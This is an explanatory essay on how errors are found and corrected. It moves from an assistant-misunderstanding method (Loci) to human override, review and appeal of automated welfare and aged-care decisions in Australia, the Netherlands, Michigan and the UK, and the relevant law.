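*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for finding where an assistant misunderstood what the user wanted. Loci keeps the conversation separate from the list of requirements the assistant has drawn from it. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci goes through everything else the user might have wanted and identifies which recorded requirements would have to be wrong in each case.

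Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." It also correctly records that the flight should be non-stop and cost under £200. It proposes the only flight that fits all three recorded requirements, and the user says no. Of the four remaining flights, two break only the recorded time requirement, one breaks only the non-stop requirement, and one breaks both the recorded time and price requirements.

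If each recorded requirement has a 0.9 chance of being right, a flight that breaks one of them gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. The flight that breaks two gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.009. The four weights add up to 0.252. The probability that a requirement is wrong is the combined weight of the flights it rules out, divided by that total:

- time: (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252, or about 68%
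- non-stop: 0.081 / 0.252, or about 32%
- price: 0.009 / 0.252, or about 4%

These probabilities can add up to more than 100% because two requirements may be wrong at once. Loci deletes the top suspect if its probability is above a high threshold, asks the user to confirm it if the probability is in a middle range, and otherwise carries on.

Morosini and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions, deliberately corrupting some of the assistant's records. At the highest error rate, the record Loci ranked as most likely to be wrong was in fact wrong in 74% of failed games, compared with 63% for a simpler method that assumes a single error. At the lowest error rate, the two methods performed about equally well.

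In a freer version, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote its own questions and made its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, it needed 8.1 more interactions on average with Loci, about 20 with the best of the simpler methods, and about 42 when starting over. When the model tried to find its own errors, recovery took considerably longer than with Loci, perhaps because the misunderstanding that caused an error also makes the error harder to spot.

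The method needs a complete list of what the user could want, and a user who does not change their mind. It works for flight and hotel bookings. A benefit office could list the possible owners of a payroll record, but would struggle to list everything a claimant might mean in a letter.

### The comparison with medicine

Doctors call a similar failure "premature closure", which means accepting a diagnosis before checking the reasonable alternatives. In another, "diagnostic momentum", a tentative diagnosis is treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next. Suppose an emergency doctor writes "probably reflux" for a patient with chest pain. This becomes "reflux" in the ward's notes, and the next doctor asks about meals and antacids but not about the patient's heart.

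Premature closure resembles the early answers in the split conversations, while momentum is closer to the tenant's file, where a possible match came to be treated as fact as it passed between offices. In both, the first interpretation also affects what people ask next, so evidence for the alternative may never be recorded.

The comparison between assistants and doctors is imperfect in several ways. Researchers can delete a model's reply and run the model again, but nobody can make a doctor forget a diagnosis. The nearest equivalent is a second doctor who examines the patient before reading the notes. Doctors also keep getting evidence from the patient's body, such as a new symptom or a treatment that does not work, whereas an assistant may learn only what the user thinks to mention. Doctors sometimes have to treat the most likely illness before they are sure, because waiting is dangerous,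 so early commitment is not always an error. Morosini and colleagues use diagnosis to illustrate their problem, but the two works they cite for it tested language models. The experiments on assistants therefore give no estimate of how often doctors make these mistakes.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a request has two possible readings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Asking which one is right takes 1 unit of time or effort, and redoing a step built on the wrong reading takes 2. The more likely reading is wrong 40% of the time, so guessing it leads to an average of 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, units of rework per step. Guessing therefore takes less effort on average than asking when one step depends on the reading, but more when two steps do, because the expected rework rises to 1.6 units.

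Suppose the likelier reading has probability p, n steps depend on it, redoing each step takes effort r, and asking a question takes effort q. Asking is worthwhile when n(1 − p)r is greater than q. With ten dependent steps in the example, this means asking when the chance of being wrong is above 5%. Only steps that differ between the readings count toward n, so an assistant can do the shared work first and ask just before the readings diverge.

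The calculation assumes that the mistake stays hidden until the end. If the user would notice it after one step, the expected loss from guessing is only 0.8, however long the task is. The calculation also assumes that the answer is reliable. If the answer points to the wrong reading one time in ten, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.2n, which is still less than 0.8n for tasks of two or more steps.

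Constant questions wear people out. A tenth question may be a far greater burden than the first, because users start to answer carelessly or give up. If a question's burden is 3 instead of 1, asking is worthwhile only when at least four later steps depend on the answer. That is a good reason to ask only about the ambiguity that affects the most later work and to guess the rest.

It is a weaker reason for today's assistants to ask less. Laban and colleagues cite research that found people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. In their own experiment, the conversations with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest on five of the six tasks. A long answer based on a wrong guess also burdens the user, who has to read it and find the mistake.

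The calculation also depends on who pays. If a benefit agency pays for the question but only a quarter of the cost of redoing the work, and the claimant pays the rest, guessing costs the agency 0.2 per step. Asking is then worthwhile for the agency only when more than five steps depend on the reading. For the agency and the claimant together, asking is still worthwhile when two steps depend on it.

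### Keeping both readings, or starting again

An assistant or an office can also carry both readings forward until evidence settles the matter, which is a small version of the fork described earlier. Suppose that work on the second reading adds 0.3 per step to the example:

| Steps that depend on the reading | Guess | Ask first | Carry both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
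| 4 | 3.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1 | 3.0 |

Carrying both interpretations forward takes the least work for up to three steps, and may be the best choice for longer if nobody is available to answer a question about which is right. The work grows quickly with each added ambiguity, since three independent ones with two readings each make eight combinations. The approach also fails when a step cannot serve both readings, as when an agency must either pay this week's rent or withhold it.

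A version that takes much less work is to proceed with one reading and write down the other, with the reason for the choice. Loci depends on such a record because it can withdraw a requirement only if the assistant has stored it separately from the rest. In the tenant's file, the note "matched on name and date of birth only" would have taken almost no effort to add, and the official would have known what to check.

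Restarting is a remedy for a first guess that has already failed. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. Their results support starting a new conversation, because models did nearly as well with all the pieces in one fresh message as with the original instruction. Asking for a summary carries a risk, since a model that has misread the user may include the misreading. Users can guard against this by checking the summary against their own messages, or by copying those messages into the new conversation instead.

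The very poor results for restarting in the guessing game come from a different procedure, in which the assistant discarded every answer except the rejected guess and had to ask its questions again, with the same chance of a misunderstanding. When Morosini and colleagues used conversations about things like hotel bookings, where a direct question quickly recovers a lost detail, restarting took 3.2 interactions on average. This was slightly fewer than the simpler ways of looking for the error, which took at least 3.3, but more than Loci, which took 2.6.

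In a benefit office, a clean restart would mean that a second official decides the case from the payroll record and the tenant's letter, without seeing the first official's conclusion. This would keep the first interpretation out of the new decision, but it would not by itself undo actions already taken, such as stopping the payment, or clear a legal label such as "fraud" that other offices may have copied.

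## Correcting one decision: override, review and appeal

A second official who reviews a case afresh can correct the decision only if the law lets them depart from the first result. In Australia's system for funding home care, an algorithm sets the funding level, and the assessor who interviews an older person about their needs may not change it, even on the day of the interview.

An *override* lets a person inside the process replace the system's output with their own decision. In a *review*, the same organisation reconsiders its decision later, usually because the affected person asks it to. An *appeal* takes the dispute to an independent body such as a tribunal. Any of the three can correct a wrong decision, but an assessor could override a result within minutes, while a tribunal may not hear the case until the result has been in force for a year.

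### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

On 1 November 2025 the Australian government started Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as cleaning, meal preparation and gardening so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the software behind it as a "rules-based algorithm", meaning that people set its rules in advance. The algorithm uses the answers to assign the applicant one of eight funding levels. A separate algorithm assigns one of four priority levels in the queue.

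The budgets below come from GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program* (2026), an official data report:

| Level | Government budget per year (A$) | Increase over the level below (A$) | Share of approvals, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,731 | – | 13.0% |
| 2 | 16,034 | 5,303 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 21,966 | 5,932 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 29,696 | 7,730 | 11.4% |
| 5 | 39,697 | 10,001 | 14.1% |
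| 6 | 48,114 | 8,417 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 58,148 | 10,034 | 13.1% |
| 8 | 78,106 | 19,958 | 16.7% |

An error of one level therefore makes a difference of about A$5,300 a year at the bottom of the scale and almost A$20,000 at the top. An error in the priority category can matter just as much, because nobody receives funded services until the department allocates them a place. At the end of March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting, three-quarters of them in the standard category. Urgent cases could expect a place within a month, and standard cases in seven to eight months.

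Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors could override the result, but the Department of Health and Aged Care removed this function before the launch without consulting providers or consumer advocates. The department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include an email headed "Dot points on override", which officials circulated 18 days before the programme began. Assessors still prepare a support plan and approve some services, as Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) explains, but only within the limits of the algorithm's result.

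### One classification, from effect to restoration

A hypothetical applicant is 84 and has Parkinson's disease. She can wash and dress in the morning, when her medication is working, but not in the evening. The questionnaire records that she can dress herself, and the algorithm puts her at level 4. The assessor thinks she needs level 5, which would give her A$10,001 more a year.

The result affects her before anyone has checked it, because it sets both her place in the queue and her eventual budget. Correcting it would be easiest at this point, since the assessor has just met her and knows what the questionnaire missed, but Australian law gives the assessor no authority to do so.

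She then receives a letter stating her level. Unless the letter also explains which answers produced that level, she cannot know whether the entry about dressing changed the result. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that applicants often do not know the specific reasoning behind their scores.

Next she has to ask for a review. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) criticises a similar reliance on complaints, which places an undue burden on people who lack the confidence, support or capacity for a formal process. Requesting a review also takes effort from someone who may be ill. Even so, according to Liao, people made 989 requests in roughly the first seven months, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year, or about ten times as many per month. These totals don't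 show whether the increase came from more errors, more publicity or a change in how many people the department assessed.

The reviewer needs the authority to reach a different result and a reason to do so, because running the same rules on the same answers would produce level 4 again. By early June the department had finalised 606 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 that Liao does not account for. The figures also do not show whether reviewers corrected people's answers or rejected the algorithm's assessment of those answers.

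Even a favourable new decision may not correct the old one. If the reviewer orders a fresh assessment in May, it will record the woman's condition at that time. If she is then given a higher level, the department could attribute the change to her decline since November and leave the November decision as it was.

Restoration is the hardest step. If she reaches level 5 six months after her funding starts, the department could add about A$5,000 to her budget for the lost months. She could buy extra care with it, but that would at best compensate her for the evenings when she had no help undressing. If she fell in the fourth month and moved to a nursing home, a larger budget for care at home would be no use to her. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story, reports that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for funding.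 It does not give the number who were wrongly classified, and some would have died however quickly help came.

### The argument for consistency

The government has a serious reason to restrict overrides. Money for aged care is limited, and the department has described standardisation as a way to allocate it consistently and equitably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). If assessors could change levels freely, two people with the same needs might get different budgets because one had a more generous assessor or a more persuasive relative. When the total is fixed, an unjustified increase for one person also leaves less for others in the queue.

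But the algorithm is consistent only in giving the same level to people with the same answers. The woman with Parkinson's could give the same answers as somebody who can dress at any hour, and they would get the same budget despite their different needs. The Hindustan Times article points out that the questionnaire combines 11 separate tools, each with its own error rate. Experts then estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and there is no public evidence that anyone checked those estimates against the care people turned out to need. If the estimates are too low for people with dementia, for example, the algorithm will consistently underfund them.

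An override would reduce errors if assessors are right more often than the algorithm when the two disagree. Suppose assessors would change 100 results, and the assessor is right in 60 of these cases, the algorithm in 25 and neither in 15. Allowing the changes would correct 60 errors and create 25. If the assessor and algorithm figures were reversed, the override would create more errors than it corrected. The department could investigate this without changing anyone's funding. Assessors could record the funding level they would have chosen, and a panel of clinicians could judge a sample of disagreements without knowing which level came from the algorithm.

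The quality of the assessors matters too. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report, the department did not verify that all assessors had the clinical qualifications it required. This is a reason to limit any override to people whose qualifications have been checked.

### The Ombudsman's report and the planned review route

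The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in a report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, he objected that assessors could not replace results they judged clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not see how answers led to results. He called the tool a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce anyone's result.

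The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 later assessments to adjust the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Liao reported, from a Senate hearing, that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction.

According to Orange City Life, Anderson wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", which directly addresses the government's main argument. The same article reports that he said many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate, but his investigation could not establish this. As EconoTimes and Social Mag both point out, it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. He bases his case for an override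 on the lack of a safeguard against errors.

He recommended a law that would let the officials who make assessment decisions replace a result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this, which does not commit it to any action, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Liao reports that assessors using that process can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding. An assessor could be tempted to adjust the answers until the system produced the funding level they thought was right. That would work as an override but leave a false description of the person in the file, and the next assessor might rely on it.

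The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Ageing Australia, an industry body, welcomed the plan because the System Governor, who heads the department, would have the final say. This would give a person authority over the result, but that person would be far removed from the interview, and someone would first have to recognise the case as exceptional and refer it to them. According to UA.News, the Ombudsman doubted that an earlier version of the plan, announced in July, was sufficient.

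An opposition bill would go further by letting qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result, requiring decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and giving people already assessed a right to reassessment. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the bill passed the Senate over the governing Labor party's opposition. Labor later moved to shut down debate on it (Aged Care Insite, 2026). In November a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including changing the law to permit human intervention at the point of assessment. Head Topics reports that Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, which is now due in November 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

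The main difference between the two proposals is that the committee's would let the assessor change the result at once, while the government's would require a case to qualify for a separate process first. Under the government's proposal, errors that nobody refers to that process will stay in place.

### What a success rate leaves out

Agencies often publish the share of appeals that succeed, and a high figure can make a system look good at correcting its errors even when most of them go uncorrected. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions. People appeal against 300 of them, and a tribunal reverses 210. The success rate is 70%, but 790 wrong decisions still stand, 700 because nobody appealed and 90 because the tribunal upheld them.

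The share of errors corrected is the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. Here that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, which is 210 of the 1,000 errors. Better hearings could not raise this much, since 700 errors would remain even if the tribunal decided every appeal correctly. Doubling the number of appeals at the same success rate would correct 420 errors.

Ranking agencies by appellants' success rates can also put them in the wrong order. A second agency with 1,000 errors might face 600 appeals against them and lose 360. Only 60% of those appeals succeed, but 640 errors stand, fewer than at the first agency.

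An override can correct errors that nobody would appeal against. If assessors at the first agency noticed and replaced half of the 1,000 wrong results, and people appealed against the rest at the same rates as before, 395 errors would stand instead of 790. If assessors also replaced correct results, they would undo some of that gain.

In the Australian figures, reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions that they either affirmed or changed (59%). Those 132 were 22% of finalised requests and 13% of the 989 requests from about seven months. The 989 requests equal only 1.6% of the 60,709 approvals that GEN Aged Care Data records for January to March alone. The Ombudsman did not establish how many classifications were wrong, so none of these percentages measures the share of errors that reviews corrected.

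The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice of denominators in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The two sides offered reversal rates for disability decisions ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that claimants appealed. Justice Powell gave such statistics little weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misjudged the evidence then in the file.

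### Whether the effect waits for the review

A challenge has *suspensive effect* if the disputed decision does not take effect until the reviewer has ruled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court required something close to this for welfare payments. A state had to offer the recipient a hearing, which could be informal, before it stopped the money. The recipient had to receive timely notice with reasons, and could speak in person, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision-maker could not have taken part in the original decision, and had to rely on the evidence at the hearing and give reasons. New York City had let recipients respond in writing, but the Court thought this unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively.

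Under such a rule, the agency would have had to tell the tenant in the earlier example about the payroll match before acting on it. If she had then asked for a hearing, her benefit would have continued and she could have paid her rent. Her landlord would have had no arrears to evict her for, and she would still have been living in her flat when the official corrected her file in week 12.

Justice Hugo Black argued in dissent that if governments could not stop payments quickly, they would investigate applicants more thoroughly before starting payments, and eligible people would stay destitute while they waited. The concern is reasonable, because a rule that protects current recipients gives an agency with a limited budget a reason to be stricter with new applicants.

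Suppose an agency wants to stop payments of $200 a week to 100 people, 30 of whom are in fact eligible. All 100 ask for a review, which takes ten weeks. If payments continue during review, the agency pays $140,000 to ineligible people and may recover none of it. If payments stop, eligible people go without $60,000, which the agency later repays. Continuing payments is worthwhile if the harm that repayment doesn't undo averages more than about $4,700 per eligible person ($140,000 divided by 30). The harm from losing a home would easily exceed that, but a late fee would not. If 50 of the 100 were eligible, the threshold would fall to $2,000. This calculation understates the case for suspensive effect, meaning continued payment during review, because it treats money paid to ineligible people as a complete loss when many of them will be poor too.

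Suspensive effect does little for a first application, because there is no earlier payment to continue. If the woman's level 4 classification were suspended until her review was decided, she would have no funding in the meantime. She would be better off with a provisional award. Nobody disputes that she should get at least level 4 funding, so the department would pay that when her turn comes, without waiting for the review, and add the difference if she wins.

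### From the original date or from now on

Under Britain's Social Security Act 1998, a *revision* normally replaces a decision from the date it first took effect, while a *supersession* normally changes it from a later date, such as the day the claimant asked for the change or the day her circumstances changed.

Suppose an official sets an award £40 a week too low, and the claimant notices after 30 weeks. A revision would give her £1,200 in arrears, while a supersession from the day of her request would give her none. The agency would count both as successful challenges in its statistics.

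Which one she gets depends partly on how quickly she acts. She can generally ask for a revision on any ground within a month, and the department can accept a late request if she has good reason, up to a limit of about 13 months. After that she needs a specific ground, such as official error, which is a mistake by the department to which nobody outside it materially contributed. The department can correct an official error at any time.

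The cause of an error can therefore decide how much money the claimant gets back. If an official typed the wrong figure, the claimant has a strong case for arrears however late she notices. If she misread an ambiguous question on a form, the department may say that she contributed to the mistake, even though many other people misread it too. To settle that, the record has to include the question, her answer and what the department did with it, not only the final amount.

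### Legal rights to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. This matters for benefit claimants because agencies often act under such a law.

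Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, human involvement keeps a decision from counting as "solely" automated only if the person involved has the authority and competence to change it. An Australian assessor would fail that test on funding, however thorough the interview, so a similar process in Europe would probably count as solely automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber's staff had played some part in the decisions, but the court was not persuaded that their role was more than symbolic.

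The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act describes a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations no longer need one of the old exceptions to make most significant decisions this way, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records, which would cover most assessments for home care. For other decisions, protection now depends more on what happens after the software has decided, so it will often reach only people who ask for it.

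Article 14(4)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. This requirement was to apply to these uses from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

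Even in Europe, this duty might not apply to a tool like Australia's. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, and a rules-based funding algorithm could fit that description. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not the software counts as AI.

Article 14 also cannot give staff a power that another law denies them. Australian assessors cannot override decisions because the legislation gives them no power to substitute their own, and adding a button to the screen would not change that. Where staff do have the power, they may seldom use it if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification. Article 14 requires that overseers be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but a caseworker who is aware of it still has to find twenty minutes to write the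 justification.

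## Correcting thousands of decisions after a system is found wrong

From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled in repeated appeals that the government had no legal basis for debts it was claiming from welfare recipients. The government did not challenge those rulings, but kept sending the same demands to everyone else until late 2019. The programme, known as Robodebt, took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, the programme treated her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight all year. She therefore appeared to have earned money while claiming benefits and to owe some of them back.

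In 2021 the judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement wrote that the government could have spared people the hardship if it had "paid heed to the Tribunal decisions" or appealed against them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes this passage and a royal commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officers. A successful appeal therefore corrected one debt but did not stop the departments from using the method.

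### From one error to all of them

Suppose the official who restores the tenant's housing benefit in week 12 suspects that the matching software has mixed up other people too. The agency's next step is to stop making new decisions that depend on the software. It can do this before it knows how common the errors are, and can restart the software if the suspicion proves wrong.

The agency then has to find the people affected. A search will produce a list if its files record "matched on name and date of birth only", but if they record only "undeclared earnings", somebody has to read every stopped claim. Officials then recompute what each person should have received and repay the difference, for which they need a current address and bank account. Finally, they try to repair later consequences, such as an eviction record or a fraud label that another office has copied, though this often depends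 on landlords, lenders and courts.

### Five cases

Robodebt's first settlement covered about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid the government A$751 million that they did not owe. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. That would bring total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

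Polish Express repeats figures from the *Guardian* on parents whose child benefit the UK tax authority stopped in 2025 because travel records suggested they had left the country. The table compares these cases with three others. Its counts of people are not strictly comparable because some include everyone who faced a demand, while others include only those an authority later recognised as victims.

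| Case | Error | Time to detection | People affected | What was restored | What could not be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Averaged yearly income to calculate fortnightly debts | Tribunal rulings from 2017; government conceded in 2019 | About 433,000 | A$751 million in payments, cancelled debts, A$112 million in compensation; A$475 million more agreed | Lives: an inquiry attributed at least three suicides to the scheme |
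| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Reclaimed whole allowances over small faults or suspected fraud | More than ten years | Roughly 40,000 recognised parents | Repayments, at least €30,000 per victim, relief from debts | Lost homes and years of family life |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Made automated findings of fraud | About two years | About 40,000 | Refunds and a US$20 million settlement | Damage from bankruptcies and seized wages |
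| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | Cancelled benefits without a judgment that the law required | 17 months, then almost 10 more to stop | 964 | A$872,963.80 to 604 people by December 2025 | A decision based on their circumstances at the time |
| Child benefit, UK | Treated incomplete travel records as signs of emigration | Within months | 17,048 wrongly stopped, out of 23,794 | Benefit for parents who showed they still qualified | The weeks without money; over 5,500 cases remained unresolved |

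The British error surfaced quickly because parents noticed a missing payment and knew that they still lived in the country. One parent had never boarded the flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. The authority hoped to save £350 million over five years. In these figures, about fifteen parents wrongly lost payments for each one who proved ineligible. The Australian job seekers were much less likely to notice an error. They had missed an appointment or another task, and the penalty matched what they had heard about the rules. Few would have known that an official now had to consider whether to impose it.

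### The law changed and the software did not

Australians on unemployment benefits have to look for work, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, people who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason move towards financial penalties. The third penalty is cancellation, which means losing four weeks' benefit and having to apply again. Until April 2022, officials had to cancel the benefit at that point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so that officials could spare someone who, for example, missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day.

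The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how software cancelled people's payments before anyone had considered whether cancellation was appropriate. An official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, recorded the failure. The software then cancelled the payment at once. By July 2024 this had happened 985 times to 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

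The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which was responsible for the policy, did not intend the new wording to change any procedure. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the wording. In April 2021, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". Within days, DEWR repeated that existing processes would stay the same, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia objected again. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that those tests checked whether the rules followed the law.

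Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to seek formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations in July. It first wrote to the affected people in June 2025, 21 months after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, but thought the draft advice gave DEWR enough reason to stop them. By waiting, DEWR left the risk of error with people who were living below the poverty line.

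The agencies kept the old rule because they believed that the amendment described what they were already doing, and the software applied it without requiring an official to reconsider. This lock-in differs from that of the railway gauge because nobody had compared the old procedure with a new one and found the change too expensive. Technical problems later made repair difficult as well. When DEWR fixed two earlier errors in the system, the fixes caused a third, which wrongly penalised 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte found the software increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that its decisions were sound.

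These cases were also unusually hard to recompute. An official had failed to exercise judgment, and a reviewer three years later could only estimate what the official would have decided, whereas an arithmetic error can be corrected exactly. DEWR chose to compensate only people who would have kept their benefit if an official had properly considered their case. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, and 604 had received an average of about A$1,445, roughly four weeks' benefit. Anyone who had also paid late fees or interest on a loan had to make another claim.

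The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged it unfair that people had to find old evidence to correct an agency's mistake. The first letter from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not tell them when or why the department had cancelled their payments, and its final letter did not state how much compensation they would get. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

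Other cancellations under the framework were faulty. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* describes a scheme for people who lost payments after refusing or leaving a job, or after failing to re-engage with employment services within four weeks of a notice. In many of the re-engagement cases, the software had cancelled the payment too early. DEWR began sending invitations in October 2026, and Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026) puts the number of people who could be compensated at more than 50,000.

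The new scheme requires less proof. A written statement will usually be enough for the lost benefit, and DEWR will usually need little evidence for other financial losses of up to A$250. Larger claims need documents or other evidence. The scheme compensates for stress or humiliation only if it accompanies a personal injury that the scheme also covers, although the Ombudsman had recommended considering non-economic losses. A person who spent a month afraid of eviction, but kept the flat and needed no treatment, may therefore get only the lost benefit.

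On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling payments to people who failed to re-engage. That same month, it began inviting people to claim for earlier cancellations. According to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026), welfare groups had urged the government to abandon the restart, warning that legal doubts remained and that vulnerable people could lose money for food or rent. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's head, Simon Duggan, had made the restart conditional on successful system tests.

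### Repayment after a family has lost its home

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance. For more than a decade, the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's allowance from parents who could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs in full, even when the gap was small. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose applications for checking, which counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing recoveries until October 2019.

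In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned the following month. Before resigning, it had promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 so that people would not have to wait for a full assessment. The authorities also cancelled many public debts, took over many private ones and temporarily stopped creditors from collecting, because the compensation could otherwise have gone straight to creditors. About 69,000 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. Assessments of further losses were still under way in 2025.

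Money can help a family that lost its house find another, but it does much less for a parent who has lost custody. A child who went to a foster family at three may be nine when the tax authority corrects the parent's record. A judge then has to decide what is best for the nine-year-old, who may barely remember living at home.

Statistics Netherlands initially found that authorities had removed more than 1,100 children of affected parents from their homes between 2015 and 2020. It later compared affected families with similar unaffected ones and found no evidence that the affair itself had made child protection measures more likely. Debt may still have been decisive in some families, but the count does not show how many children would have stayed at home without it.

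### When the records are old

From about 2003 to December 2020, Australia's benefit agency unlawfully divided people's wages between benefit fortnights, a practice called income apportionment. In a 2023 investigation summarised by Austaxpolicy, the Ombudsman found that the agencies should have made more progress in correcting the results, given how long they had known of the problem.

Suppose a payslip shows A$700 for two weeks, and a woman's first fortnight on benefit began in the second of those weeks. The agency would split her pay evenly and count A$350 against her benefit. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that she had no other earnings and that benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150:

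| When she did the work | Pay that should count | Correct reduction | Reduction after apportionment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first week | A$0 | A$0 | A$100 |
| Half in each week | A$350 | A$100 | A$100 |
| All in the second week | A$700 | A$275 | A$100 |

A correct calculation could therefore give her A$100 back or show that the agency had overpaid her by A$175. The payslip is the same in all three cases, so officials need to know which days she worked. Australian employers have to keep pay records for only seven years, so an employer could lawfully have destroyed a 2004 timesheet in 2011, nine years before the practice ended.

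The method of recalculation was also in dispute. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a tribunal ruling in August 2024 cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating the debts, but the department announced in October that it would continue with its own interpretation of the law. This let it clear old cases sooner, at the risk of having to calculate them a third time if a court disagreed.

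### Deadlines, missing people and new staff

A limitation period, the time within which a person must bring a legal claim, can expire before anyone knows that a system is faulty. People who sued Michigan over MiDAS had to give notice within six months of the event that gave rise to their claim. The state argued that this event was the fraud notice. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the period began when the state took their money, for example by seizing a tax refund. On that basis, only two of the three named claimants had acted in time.

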